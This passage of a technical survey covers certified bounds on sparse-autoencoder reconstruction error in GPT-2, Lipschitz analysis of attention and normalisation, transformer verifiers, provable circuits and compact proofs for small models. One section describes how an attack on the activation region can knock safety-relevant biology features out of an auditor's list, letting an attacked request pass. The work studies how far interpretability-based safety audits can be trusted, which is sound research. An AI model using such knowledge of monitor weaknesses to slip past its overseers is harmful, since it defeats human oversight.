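Ladner and Althoff also retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6 to make its error easier to bound. One method, adversarial training, adds the bad activations found by PGD to the training data. This makes a network harder to attack, but as Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, explain, the network often remains hard to verify because its enclosures still accumulate large approximation errors. Their alternative, set-based training, computes the enclosure during training and penalises its size. For the autoencoder, the loss is

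(1 − τ) · (reconstruction loss at the centre) + τ · (size of the enclosure),

with τ = 0.1 by default.

On the paraphrase boxes, set-based training reduced the median certified bound by about 90%, to around 50. Ladner and Althoff also report that the volume of the certified error set shrank by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹. That factor is the same roughly tenfold reduction raised to the power of 768, the number of coordinates, so it isn't further evidence of success. For a quarter of the test sentences, however, the bound after set-based training was still above 870, and the worst was 51,200.

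They then tested boxes with the same radius ε in every coordinate. The median certified bounds were:

| Radius ε | Standard | Adversarial training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

At the smallest radius, retraining made the bound almost three times worse. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. As a box shrinks to a point, the best possible bound approaches the ordinary error at that point, so the retrained autoencoder probably reconstructs unperturbed activations less well. They acknowledge this loss but call it slight. The fully retrained autoencoder's mean squared error on the original sentences was 16, while versions fine-tuned with only a low-rank update to the weights, which takes less compute, had errors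 between 123 and 766. The rank-32 version had the error of 766 even though its certified bound was 61, close to the 50 from full retraining, so a good bound on the paraphrase boxes doesn't imply a good reconstruction of the original sentence.

For every method, the bounds grow much faster than the radius. Increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the standard bound by 160. The figures at 0.5 are rough, since the search reached 51,200 by doubling 100 nine times, but they are far too large to be useful. The paraphrase boxes have much smaller bounds despite a median radius of 0.69, presumably because the radius describes a box's widest coordinate and most of the others are narrower.

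The set-based retraining achieved its smaller bounds with fewer active features, about 14 per original sentence, down from 74, even though the loss included no sparsity penalty. A shorter list of features is easier to read, but Ladner and Althoff report no check that the retrained features still match their old labels, and they retrained on only 600 sentences.

Even the improved bound is weak. It applies to each coordinate separately, so δ = 50 in 768 dimensions allows an error vector of length

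50 · √768 ≈ 1,386.

By comparison, Lee and Heimersheim found that two real GPT-2 activations are about 82 apart on average at the layer they studied. The certificate therefore allows an error many times larger than that distance. To guarantee an error length of at most 20 in 1,000 dimensions, as in the running example, a per-coordinate certificate would need δ ≈ 0.63.

The actual errors are probably much shorter than 1,386, since an error that long would have to reach its limit in every coordinate at the same activation. The bound is loose partly because only δ is reported. The zonotope from which δ is derived also describes how the errors in different coordinates vary together, so it could give a tighter bound on the error's length, or on its component in a chosen direction.

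### Do the same features stay active?

A small error is not much use to an auditor if the list of features changes with every rewording. Ladner and Althoff compare the 20 strongest features on the original sentence with the 20 strongest at another point in the box. They measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features the two lists share divided by the number that appear in either.

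Attacks could change the lists drastically. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, minor rewordings lowered the index to 0.27 at the worst layer, and major ones lowered it to 0.05. The lists from the other models' autoencoders changed less under minor rewordings, with worst-layer values between 0.37 and 0.62.

The main example is a question about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology, and all four had left the top eight at the attacked point. An auditor who relied on the features might have refused the original request but allowed the attacked version. However, the attack searched the whole box, so this doesn't establish that any actual paraphrase would fool the auditor.

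The ranges used to bound the error also give a guarantee in the other direction. A feature is certain to stay in the top K if fewer than K others can ever reach its lowest possible strength. If s of the original K features are certain to stay, then at least s features are shared and at most 2K − s appear in either list, so

J ≥ s / (2K − s).

In the tests at layer 6 of GPT-2, only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay, which guarantees an index of just 0.05 to 0.08. Retraining helped only slightly. The autoencoder may not be the only cause of this instability, because GPT-2's predicted next token changed on 21% of the minor paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful list of features should change too.

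The same ranges give a stronger result about which features are absent, which may matter more to a safety argument. If the highest possible input to a ReLU feature is below zero, the feature is off everywhere in the box. At layer 6, this holds for about 16,000 of the 24,576 features on average. A claim that a particular feature never becomes active could therefore often be proved exactly, even where the bound on the error is poor.

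### From one layer to the whole model

Each of these certificates covers a single layer. Ideally, a verifier would start with a region containing every synonym combination at the model's input and carry it through all the layers. Existing methods can enclose the possible outputs of attention layers and MLPs, but the enclosures tend to grow until they are uninformative, and the whole model may be too large for one calculation.

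Ladner and Althoff propose linking the layers instead. A verifier would compute a set containing every output a block can produce from its input box, then check that this set fits inside the next block's input box. If this check passed at every step, and the first box contained all the paraphrases, the certificates would then apply to sentences.

The boxes are still too small for this. Ladner and Althoff estimate that they are too small by about a factor of five at layer 6 of GPT-2. One option is to enlarge them, but that would probably make the bound much looser. In the table above, increasing the radius fivefold from 0.1 raised the bound from 95 to about 18,000, even after set-based training. The increase might be smaller for paraphrase boxes, which have a different shape. The other options are to give the verifier more time or to retrain the language model so that its blocks spread their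 inputs less. Retraining the model would be a much bigger change than retraining an autoencoder.

Related work on attention shows how tempting it is to relax soundness here. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify properties such as whether an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same token. Their method distinguished two GPT-2 heads that earlier research had put in the same category: for a tiny perturbation of the input, they could certify one head on all 60 test prompts and the other on only 1.7% of them.

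Those results cover the first layer and are proven. For later layers, Zhang and colleagues replace the preceding blocks with a linear approximation, estimate the remaining error from samples, and multiply that estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call the results sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests. But samples can miss the worst case, so a certificate that depends on this estimate could be false. They also have a proven bound, but it is far looser. On a small four-layer test model, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the proven bound. Their perturbations are also small, at 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token.

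Ladner and Althoff's certificates have no such gap within their boxes, but they limit only the size of e. An error of 50 in one coordinate might leave the model's answer unchanged or reverse it, depending on how strongly the later layers respond to it.

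## What follows if the error is treated as the worst possible perturbation?

The most cautious way to use a bound on the error's size, like those of Ladner and Althoff, is to assume that the error points in the most harmful direction, then check whether the conclusion still holds. This requires no knowledge of what the error contains, but it certifies very little when errors are as large as those current autoencoders leave.

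### The margin certificate

Let s(x) be the safety score that the rest of the model computes from an activation x, with behaviour unsafe when the score is above 0. Suppose that the reconstruction's score is at most −m, that the error is no longer than r, and that s has Lipschitz constant K. If m > K · r, the model is safe on x as well as on x̂. The proof takes two lines:

s(x) ≤ s(x̂) + K · ‖x − x̂‖

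≤ −m + K · r < 0.

The first line follows from the definition of K, and the second from the bounds on the score and the error. The same proof covers a set X if both bounds hold for every activation in X. K only has to hold for the pairs of x and x̂ that can occur.

In the running example, the margin is 5, the error has length 20 and K is 1. The certificate fails because 5 is less than 20. The worst error of that length is 20w, which lies along the safety direction and moves the score from −5 to +15.

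For the certificate to succeed, the error would have to be shorter than 5, so its squared length would be less than 5²/100² = 0.25% of the activation's, instead of 4%. That requires a sixteenfold reduction, or four halvings. On the trend Zhuo and colleagues measured, each halving takes about 76 times as many features, so four would take over 30 million times as many.

Because the score here is linear, the certificate is already exact, and a cleverer proof would not improve it. An error of length 20 could make the behaviour unsafe. A guarantee therefore needs a larger margin or some information about the error's direction. An auditor could certify only the activations whose reconstructions score below −20 and abstain on the rest. But few might qualify, because an activation of length 100 pointing in a random direction in 1,000 dimensions would typically score about 3 above or below zero.

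If δ bounds each coordinate of the error instead of its length, the largest possible shift is δ times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. If w is spread evenly over all 1,000 coordinates, that sum is about 31.6, so δ must be below about 0.16 to keep the shift smaller than a margin of 5. If w has only one non-zero coordinate, any δ below 5 is enough.

### Later layers multiply the constant

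In a real model, the error passes through many layers before it reaches the output. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, state the standard rule: when one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants. If each layer has a constant of 1.5, then an error that enters 12 layers before the output can grow by a factor of

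1.5¹² ≈ 130.

With K = 130, a margin of 5 tolerates only errors shorter than about 0.04. The square of that length is 0.000015% of the squared length in the running example.

A constant of 1.5 per layer is also optimistic. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so its total constant can be 1 plus the constant of what it adds. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that the bound can double at every layer even if what each block adds has a constant of only 1. Over twelve layers, that doubling gives a factor of 4,096. If an argument uses reconstructions at several layers, each reconstruction adds its own error, multiplied by its own constant.

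The product can be far too high, because the layers may not all stretch the error most in the same direction. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple fully connected networks, as Kim and colleagues note, so in practice one has to accept some looseness.

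### Why attention has no global constant

The situation is worse for the attention used in standard transformers. An attention head gives each token a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it can attend to. The weights come from dot products between the token's "query" and those tokens' "keys", both linear functions of the activations. Softmax turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1.

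Kim and colleagues proved that no finite K covers such a head if activations can be arbitrarily large. In the simplest version of their proof, each activation is a single number, and token i gives token j a weight proportional to exp(a · xᵢ · xⱼ), where a is a fixed non-zero number. When xᵢ = 0, all the scores are 0 and the output is the plain average of the N tokens. The rate at which this output changes as xᵢ moves is

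a · Var(x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N.

The variance grows without limit as the other tokens move apart, so the rate of change does too.

For example, suppose a = 1 and three tokens have activations 0, 100 and −100. The first token's output is 0. If its activation changes to 0.01, its scores become roughly 0, 1 and −1, its weights become 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and its output jumps to about 57.5. The head has amplified the change by a factor of 5,750.

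If the activations stay within a bounded region, a Lipschitz constant does exist, but it depends on the region. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the known bounds grow with sequence length and activation size. Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention with a global constant. It scores tokens by the distance between query and key instead of their dot product, and computes queries and keys with the same weights. Their bound still grows somewhat faster than the square root of the sequence length, and a developer would have to train the model with this attention from the start.

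### What normalisation layers change

GPT-2 normalises each activation before passing it to attention or to an MLP. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, gives the formula for this step, called layer normalisation:

LN(x) = g ⊙ Px / √(‖Px‖²/d + ε) + b.

Here P subtracts the average coordinate from every coordinate, d is the number of coordinates, ε is a tiny positive constant, g and b are a learned gain and bias, and ⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication.

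The output of layer normalization is bounded however large its input x is. Zhang and colleagues prove that no coordinate can exceed √(d − 1), about 27.7 in GPT-2, before the gain and bias are applied. Attention therefore only receives inputs from a bounded region, so the counterexample with ever more distant tokens no longer applies.

However, normalisation itself has a large constant, because it stretches short vectors. Near Px = 0, before the gain is applied, it multiplies small movements by 1/√ε, which is about 316 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁵. If the rest of each layer had a constant of 1, multiplying the constants of GPT-2's 24 attention and MLP layers would give a bound of about 10⁶⁰.

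Real activations are far from zero. For an activation of length 100 in 1,000 dimensions whose coordinates average zero, normalisation multiplies small movements by √1000/100 ≈ 0.32. The global constant is a thousand times larger. So a useful bound has to be restricted to the region that the activations and their reconstructions occupy.

### Pushing the whole set through the later layers

A verifier can bound the effect of the worst possible error without computing a single K. It starts from the ball of radius r around x̂, which must contain x because x = x̂ + e. It then encloses every output the later layers can produce from that ball, much as Ladner and Althoff's verifier encloses the outputs of one autoencoder. If the safety score is negative throughout the final enclosure, the behaviour on x is safe. For a set of inputs, the starting region must contain such a ball around every reconstruction.

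Attention is again the main obstacle. Ataei shows that the difficulty comes from multiplying a varying query by varying keys, not from the softmax. If every coordinate can vary within its own range, finding the exact worst case for one head is NP-hard even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, the worst case is efficient to compute.

This distinction matters for reconstruction error. Replacing the activation of one early token leaves the later tokens' queries unchanged in the next attention layer, so each later token is an easy case there. But the later tokens attend to the altered one, so their own activations now vary, and so do their queries in the layer after that.

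Many verifiers bound the product of a query coordinate q and a key coordinate k between two planes, which loses precision. For example, if q and k both range from −1 to 1, any plane that stays above their product has a height of at least 1 at q = k = 0, where the product is 0. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves on earlier methods by searching over blends of two valid planes for each product.

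They tested sentiment classifiers with up to six layers and the four-layer TinyBERT, allowing perturbations to one word at a time. On six-layer models, their method certified perturbations up to 3.6 times as large as the previous method could. These proofs cover whole transformers, but the models are tiny by current standards. The six-layer ones also use a simplified normalisation that omits the division by the activation's spread. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as at a very early stage.

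The certified share also falls quickly as the perturbation grows. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) tests its method on small attention networks that classify images of handwritten digits. When each pixel could change by 0.02, the method certified 12.9% of the correctly classified images, while CROWN, a standard verifier, certified 3.3%. At 0.03, the method certified only 1.2%. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that their softmax bound is the tightest possible for a verifier that uses only the range of each attention score. Any tighter bound has to use how the scores vary together or how they relate to the vectors being averaged.

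Ataei's certificate uses some of that information. On individual heads of GPT-2 small, it was typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN and a refined version of CROWN. When a standard verifier fails to certify a model, loose bounds may therefore be more responsible than the model's sensitivity to perturbation. But these tests covered single heads and applied perturbations after normalisation, so they do not show the effect of the normalisation step or how bounds loosen across layers.

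Zhang and colleagues studied the largest models in this line of work. For GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), they report that the predicted next token was stable on 20 of 50 prompts, or 45 of 50 when they considered only the 20 most likely tokens as alternatives. For GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), they certified 41% of their queries about which token gets the most attention in the second layer, taking about 45 minutes per sample. All these results rely on the sampled error estimates described earlier, so they are not full proofs.

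The perturbations are also very small. For the next-token result, each coordinate of the input vectors could move by up to 0.002. Ladner and Althoff's bound for GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder was around 50 per coordinate even after retraining, about 25,000 times as large. The comparison isn't exact because activations are larger at layer 6 than at the input, but that difference in scale seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

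### Training the model to be less sensitive

Instead of analysing a sensitive model, a developer could train one that has a small Lipschitz constant by design. Newhouse and colleagues did this for transformers with up to 145 million parameters. After every training step, they limit how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. They also make three changes to the architecture:

- In a model with N layers, a block outputs (N−1)/N · x + 1/N · block(x) instead of x + block(x). If the block's constant is 1, so is the constant of this weighted average.
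- Attention divides its scores by the length of the query vector's list of numbers, instead of by the square root of that length. This gives attention a constant of 1 as long as its inputs are small enough.
- The model has no layer normalisation.

To compute the overall bound, they first work out how large the activations can get at each layer, then combine the layers' constants. They trained the 145-million-parameter models on internet text and measured how often each one predicted the next token correctly:

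| Largest stretch allowed per matrix | Certified Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation entry observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| No limit (standard model) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a bound of 10 loses almost half of the standard model's accuracy. The one that matches the standard model needed four times as much training text, and its bound of K = 10²⁶⁴ is useless because a margin of 5 then allows an error of length at most 5 × 10⁻²⁶⁴.

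The true constant of that model is probably much lower. Newhouse and colleagues note that its activations stayed small on a batch of 393,000 tokens, which suggests that it operates far from the worst case. This observation can't support a certificate, though, because the model might behave differently on other inputs.

Even the bound of 10 is weaker than it looks, because it limits the root-mean-square change across all the model's output scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, as in GPT-2, a single score could change by √50,000 ≈ 224 for a root-mean-square change of only 1, if the others stayed fixed.

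A small constant K is not enough, because the certificate depends on the ratio m/K. Dividing all of a model's output scores by 10 makes both K and every margin m ten times smaller, so the ratio stays the same. Newhouse and colleagues report accuracy but not margins, so we cannot work out from their results how large an error each model could tolerate.

The results on smaller tasks are more encouraging. A transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2, and had a lower prediction loss than a standard baseline, although the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. For a small image classifier without attention, the new training methods reduced the bound from about 7,619 to 15.2 at the same accuracy of 45%. So low sensitivity doesn't always reduce performance. But the bound grows rapidly with depth unless the limit on each matrix is 1, and at 145 million parameters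 that limit lowered accuracy too much.

### Proving that a circuit matches its model

Worst-case reasoning has produced complete proofs for circuits, a related kind of explanation. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing the activations of all the other parts with zeros or averages, which is called patching, and checking that the output barely changes. The parts outside the circuit play much the same role as reconstruction error, because the explanation leaves them out but they still affect the output.

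Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace this test with two provable conditions. Let G be the full network, C the circuit, and f_C(z; α) the circuit's output on input z when the outside parts have the activations α. A circuit is *input-robust* on a region Z, with tolerance t, if

‖f_C(z; α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ t for every z in Z,

where α is fixed, for example at zero. It is *patching-robust* if, for a given input z₀,

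‖f_C(z₀; α) − f_G(z₀)‖ ≤ t for every α that the outside parts can produce on inputs in Z.

The second condition is closer to the problem of reconstruction error, because the unexplained activations vary and the guarantee must hold for all of them. But they vary only over values the network can produce on inputs in Z. This is less pessimistic than allowing any error in a ball, which also contains many errors that never occur.

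Hadad and colleagues check these conditions with a verifier that bounds the difference between the network's output and the circuit's, much as Ladner and Althoff did for autoencoders. Their search starts with the whole network as the circuit. It removes one component at a time and keeps each removal only if the verifier can prove that the condition still holds.

They tested four small vision models. The components were single neurons in the digit classifier and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) in the others. For comparison, they also built circuits in the usual way, by checking the output only on sample images, and then asked the verifier whether those circuits were robust:

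| Task | Components | Input-robust | Patching-robust, chosen with zeros | Patching-robust, chosen with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

All the circuits from the provable search satisfied their condition by construction. The failure rate of the ordinary circuits is more informative, since they too matched the network on the samples. The percentages exclude checks that timed out, which were rare for input robustness but made up 31% of the CIFAR-10 patching checks.

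Provable circuits were not always bigger. For handwritten digits, the provable patching-robust circuits had 17 neurons on average, compared with 20 for circuits chosen by setting activations to zero. Setting an activation to zero can be a harsher test than setting it to any value the network would produce on nearby inputs. However, provable circuits took much longer to find. Each input-robust circuit for the digit classifier took about 10 minutes, and each patching-robust circuit for CIFAR-10 took about 90 minutes, while the ordinary circuits took under a second.

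The guarantees cover very little, though. Each circuit applies only to small regions around three images, and the digit classifier has only 10,479 parameters. Some circuits also include almost the whole network, which makes them easy to certify but means they explain almost nothing. When Hadad and colleagues increased the allowed change per pixel from 0.01 to 0.05, the digit classifier's average input-robust circuit grew from 16 neurons to 29, nearly the whole network. The patching-robust circuits for CIFAR-10 contained about 66 of the 72 filters.

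### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The main argument for worst-case treatment is that it doesn't rely on assumptions about what the error contains. If an autoencoder had no feature for the safety direction, as in the earlier example, the margin certificate would correctly certify nothing, provided the bound on the error's length also holds for unsafe inputs. The certificate also holds against an attacker who searches X for the inputs on which the error does the most damage.

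The objection is that many safe models will also fail certification. In the running example, an error in a random direction would move the score by about 0.6, while the certificate allows for a change of 20. Real errors affect the output more than random ones, but the measurements give no evidence that they usually line up with one particular direction.

Part of this pessimism comes from imprecise calculation, which better verifiers can reduce. Ataei's gains over CROWN are an example. The rest comes from describing the error only by its length, so it would remain even with a perfect verifier. In the running example, such a verifier would still find the error 20w and reject the claim.

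A more promising approach, following Hadad and colleagues, is to allow only the errors that can occur on X. If a proof showed that w·e never exceeds 3 on X, a margin of 5 would be enough, however large the error was in other directions. For a single linear score, Ladner and Althoff's method could be adapted to bound w·e directly. For a deep network, the verifier would have to track how the error varies with the reconstruction through all the later layers.

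But a verifier that perfectly tracked the reconstruction and the error together would in effect be tracking x, since x = x̂ + e. It could then verify the original model on X directly, and the autoencoder would add nothing to the proof.

The features would still be useful for describing sets of inputs that a verifier could not otherwise specify. An auditor would like a guarantee for every prompt on which no weapons feature is active, a far larger set than the paraphrases of one sentence. Knowing that those features are inactive restricts the activation in some directions, but in all the others the auditor may know only the error's length, and then still needs a margin greater than K · r.

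## What does a proof pay for the parts of a model it cannot explain?

Unexplained parts of a model make a proof about it longer or weaker. The proof is longer if it includes an exact calculation of what those parts do on every input, and weaker if it relies on a worst-case bound on their effect, as the margin certificate does. Gross and colleagues studied this trade-off using compact proofs, which are proofs about a specific model that can be checked with much less computation than running the model on every input would take.

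In the running example, computing w·e for each of a million activations would give the exact scores, but it would have no advantage over running the original model a million times. Assuming the worst value, 20, for every activation takes no work but certifies few of them. A proof that is both short and strong would require some understanding of the error, such as why it never points far along the safety direction w.

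### How a compact proof works

The theorems have the form

E[score(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where M is the model, t is an input, l is the correct answer and E is the average over a stated distribution of inputs. The score can be any measure of performance that someone can define exactly. Gross and colleagues give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes b a lower bound on accuracy.

Each proof combines a program, C, with a mathematical argument, Q. The program takes the model's weights and returns a number. The argument establishes that this number is never higher than the true performance, whatever the weights are. Running C on the actual model then gives b. Because Q holds for any weights, a wrong explanation of the model can't produce a false certificate. It only makes C return a lower number. (Q is about exact real numbers, so a complete proof would also have to cover the rounding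 errors discussed earlier. Gross and colleagues leave this for future work.)

Q is short compared with the calculation, so a proof's length is measured by the number of arithmetic operations in C. This excludes the effort of finding the proof. In Filan's March 2025 podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross stresses that "compact" means quick to check, and that such a proof may take a long time to find. Tightness is b divided by the model's true accuracy.

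Someone who doesn't understand a model can still prove a lower bound on its accuracy by running it on only some of the inputs, which makes the proof shorter but the bound weaker. If the model gets half of all possible inputs right in these runs, its accuracy is at least 50%, whatever it does on the rest. An explanation is useful if it proves a higher bound with the same number of operations.

Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as pessimal ablation. Ablation means replacing the parts that an explanation leaves out. The circuit tests described earlier replace them with zeros or averages, while these proofs use the values that hurt performance most. If the model still reaches accuracy b with those values, it must reach at least b with the real ones.

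### Finding the largest of four numbers

Their main example is Max-of-4, the task of picking the largest of four whole numbers. They trained 151 models on it from different random starting points. Each model has one attention head, 32-dimensional activations, and no MLPs or normalisation. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

All the models seem to solve the task the same way. At the last position, the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 49 and the other two are much smaller, 50 gets about 77% of the attention. If the second largest is 47 instead, 50 gets about 98%.

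To analyse this, Gross and colleagues multiply the model's weight matrices together into five tables:

- The attention table gives the score that each possible last number assigns to each number in the sequence.
- The copying table gives the effect on each possible answer of attending to each number.
- The direct-path table gives the effect of the last number on the answer without going through attention.
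- Two small tables give the effects of a number's position, one on attention and one on copying.

Position hardly matters to the model's accuracy, which averaged 99.92% before the researchers set the effect of position on attention to zero and 99.93% after. The copying table works as expected for numbers above about 6, and the largest of four random numbers is almost never smaller than that.

### Three proofs of different lengths

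The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding.

The cubic proof uses the fact that the model gets the right answer by attending mostly to one number. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of two distracting numbers can't disrupt the answer more than the worse of the two would alone. The proof therefore only has to check "pure" sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For example, if the model answers 50 on (12, 12, 50, 20), (30, 30, 50, 20) and the other pure sequences made from these numbers, it must also answer 50 on (12, 30, 50, 20).

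The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64 here) and does not depend on sequence length. The proof also assumes the most harmful order of the numbers instead of checking every order. If a case fails under these assumptions, the proof counts the model's answers on the sequences that depend on it as wrong.

A cubic proof would still be far too long for a language model, since GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give about 10¹⁴ combinations of three. The sub-cubic proofs therefore consider only two numbers at a time and make pessimistic assumptions about the third. For instance, the model attends little to numbers far below the largest, so the proof doesn't distinguish between them and assumes the worst case for each.

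This doesn't work for numbers just below the largest, which get too much attention, so the proof counts the model as wrong on any sequence that contains one. If the required gap is 3, for example, about 12% of all sequences have a number 1 or 2 below the largest, and the proof counts all of them as errors before doing any calculation.

The results, averaged over the 151 models, were:

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Accuracy proved |
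|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

The operation counts and dimensions are approximate, because Gross and colleagues round them to the nearest power of two.

With 34 million operations, the brute-force baseline would check about four of the 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof certifies 95.3% of the 16.8 million, and its guarantee holds for every sequence in that set, not just on average.

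The advantage grows with longer inputs. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues put at 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. Their cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%.

Unexplained dimensionality measures how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers the proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't predict them. Brute force treats the whole model as a black box that gives 64 scores, one per answer, for each of 64⁴ sequences, which makes 64⁵ numbers, or about 1.1 billion. The five tables behind the cubic proof have only 12,800 entries in total, which is in line with the figure of 16,000.

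The measure is rough because it counts unexplained numbers without considering how much they matter, and it barely distinguishes between sub-cubic proofs whose guarantees range from almost nothing to 70%.

The copying table is one unexplained part of the model that makes the proofs longer. Gross and colleagues don't understand how the model copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions, and they found no way to bound the result with little computation. All their proofs therefore compute the table in full.

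### Getting a stronger bound for free

Much of the sub-cubic proof's strength comes from what Gross and colleagues call the "mean+diff" trick. Suppose that the right answer's lead over a wrong one is F + G. F depends on the largest number and the last one, while G depends on the largest number and one of the others. Suppose also that the largest number can only be A or B:

| Largest number | F (varies with the last number) | G (varies with the other number) |
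|---|---|---|
| A | 10 or 12 | −8 or −7 |
| B | 0 or 2 | 3 or 4 |

The smallest possible lead is 10 − 8 = 2, so the model is always right. But checking this directly means going through every combination of three numbers. A shorter proof could find the minimum of F and the minimum of G separately and add them, which gives 0 − 8 = −8. This bound is too pessimistic to prove anything, because it takes F from row B and G from row A, and the largest number can't be both.

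The trick works because F depends mainly on the largest number. The average of F is 11 for A and 1 for B. Adding these averages to G gives a smallest total of 11 − 8 = 3. F is never more than 1 below its average, so the lead is at least 3 − 1 = 2. This happens to be the exact answer, although no step involved more than two numbers at once.

In the sub-cubic proof, the trick raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations, which shows that understanding can strengthen a proof without making it longer. If F varied a lot with the last number, the trick might give a worse bound than the simple method, but the bound would still be true.

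### Why small leftovers ruin the bound

The attention table shows why a nearly complete explanation may not be enough. The table is very close to a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one patterns, ordered by strength. Here the first pattern has a strength of about 7,800 and the second about 13. The first pattern matches the explanation's prediction that scores increase with the size of the number being attended to and barely depend on the last number.

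The rest of the table does nothing useful by ordinary tests. Gross told Filan that replacing the table with its first pattern probably even improves the model. But the rest isn't exactly zero, so a proof still has to bound its effect.

The table is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each one, found no pattern in what was left, and called it noise. The product of the four leftovers was small. In the model they studied most closely, it changes the difference between any two scores in the same row by less than 1.85. After the usual division by √32, this is about 0.33, or roughly a quarter of the effect of raising a number by 1.

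But the shortest proofs avoid multiplying the matrices, so they have to bound each leftover separately and assume that the four combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues did this with rank-one approximations of the factors, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial.

Suppose, for example, all the entries in the leftovers have the same size but random signs. Each entry of the final product is then a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. Most of them cancel, so the sum is typically √32,768 ≈ 181 times as large as a single term. A proof that uses only the sizes of the entries must allow for all 32,768 terms having the same sign, which makes its bound about 181 times too large. One of the main tools in these proofs, the "max row-diff" trick, has this weakness because it replaces some entries with their absolute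 values.

Better methods of bounding the leftovers reduce the loss, but it is still large. A proof that multiplies neighbouring factors of the attention table guarantees 67.5% accuracy. Skipping that multiplication lowers the guarantee to 31.6% and saves only about half the operations. The difference is even larger for the direct-path table. When Gross and colleagues used only singular values to bound its leftover, the proof covered about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, presumably ones in which all four numbers are the same. The max row-diff trick raised the guarantee to 63.3%.

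They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. The numbers happen to cancel, and the only way to confirm this is to do the calculation.

In a comment on the work, one of the researchers described testing whether the leftovers were noise by replacing them with random numbers that had similar statistics and recomputing the error bound. The bound for the real leftovers was about four standard deviations worse than for the random ones, so the leftovers were not pure noise. The researcher suggested that this was because training gives the model more practice with some numbers than others. For example, the largest number is at least 32 in about 94% of random sequences.

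Gross and colleagues suggest getting around the problem by moving from worst-case to typical-case arguments. Treating these leftovers as random in such an argument would have underestimated their effect.

The size of the unexplained part also matters. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantees were tighter for models whose attention tables were closer to rank one. For one type, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. Across different types of proof, more understanding goes with weaker guarantees, because proofs that use more of the explanation are shorter, and a shorter proof relies more heavily on an explanation that is slightly wrong.

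An autoencoder's reconstruction error is a much harder case. The second pattern in the attention table is about 600 times weaker than the first, while the error in the running example is a fifth as long as the activation. The error also changes with every input and, in a real model, passes through many nonlinear layers.

### Modular addition

The Max-of-4 models have no MLPs, so they avoid one of the main difficulties. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a model with an MLP of 512 neurons that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but had checked the step in between only by running the model on every input.

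Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. For a few frequencies k, the neurons together compute something close to

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

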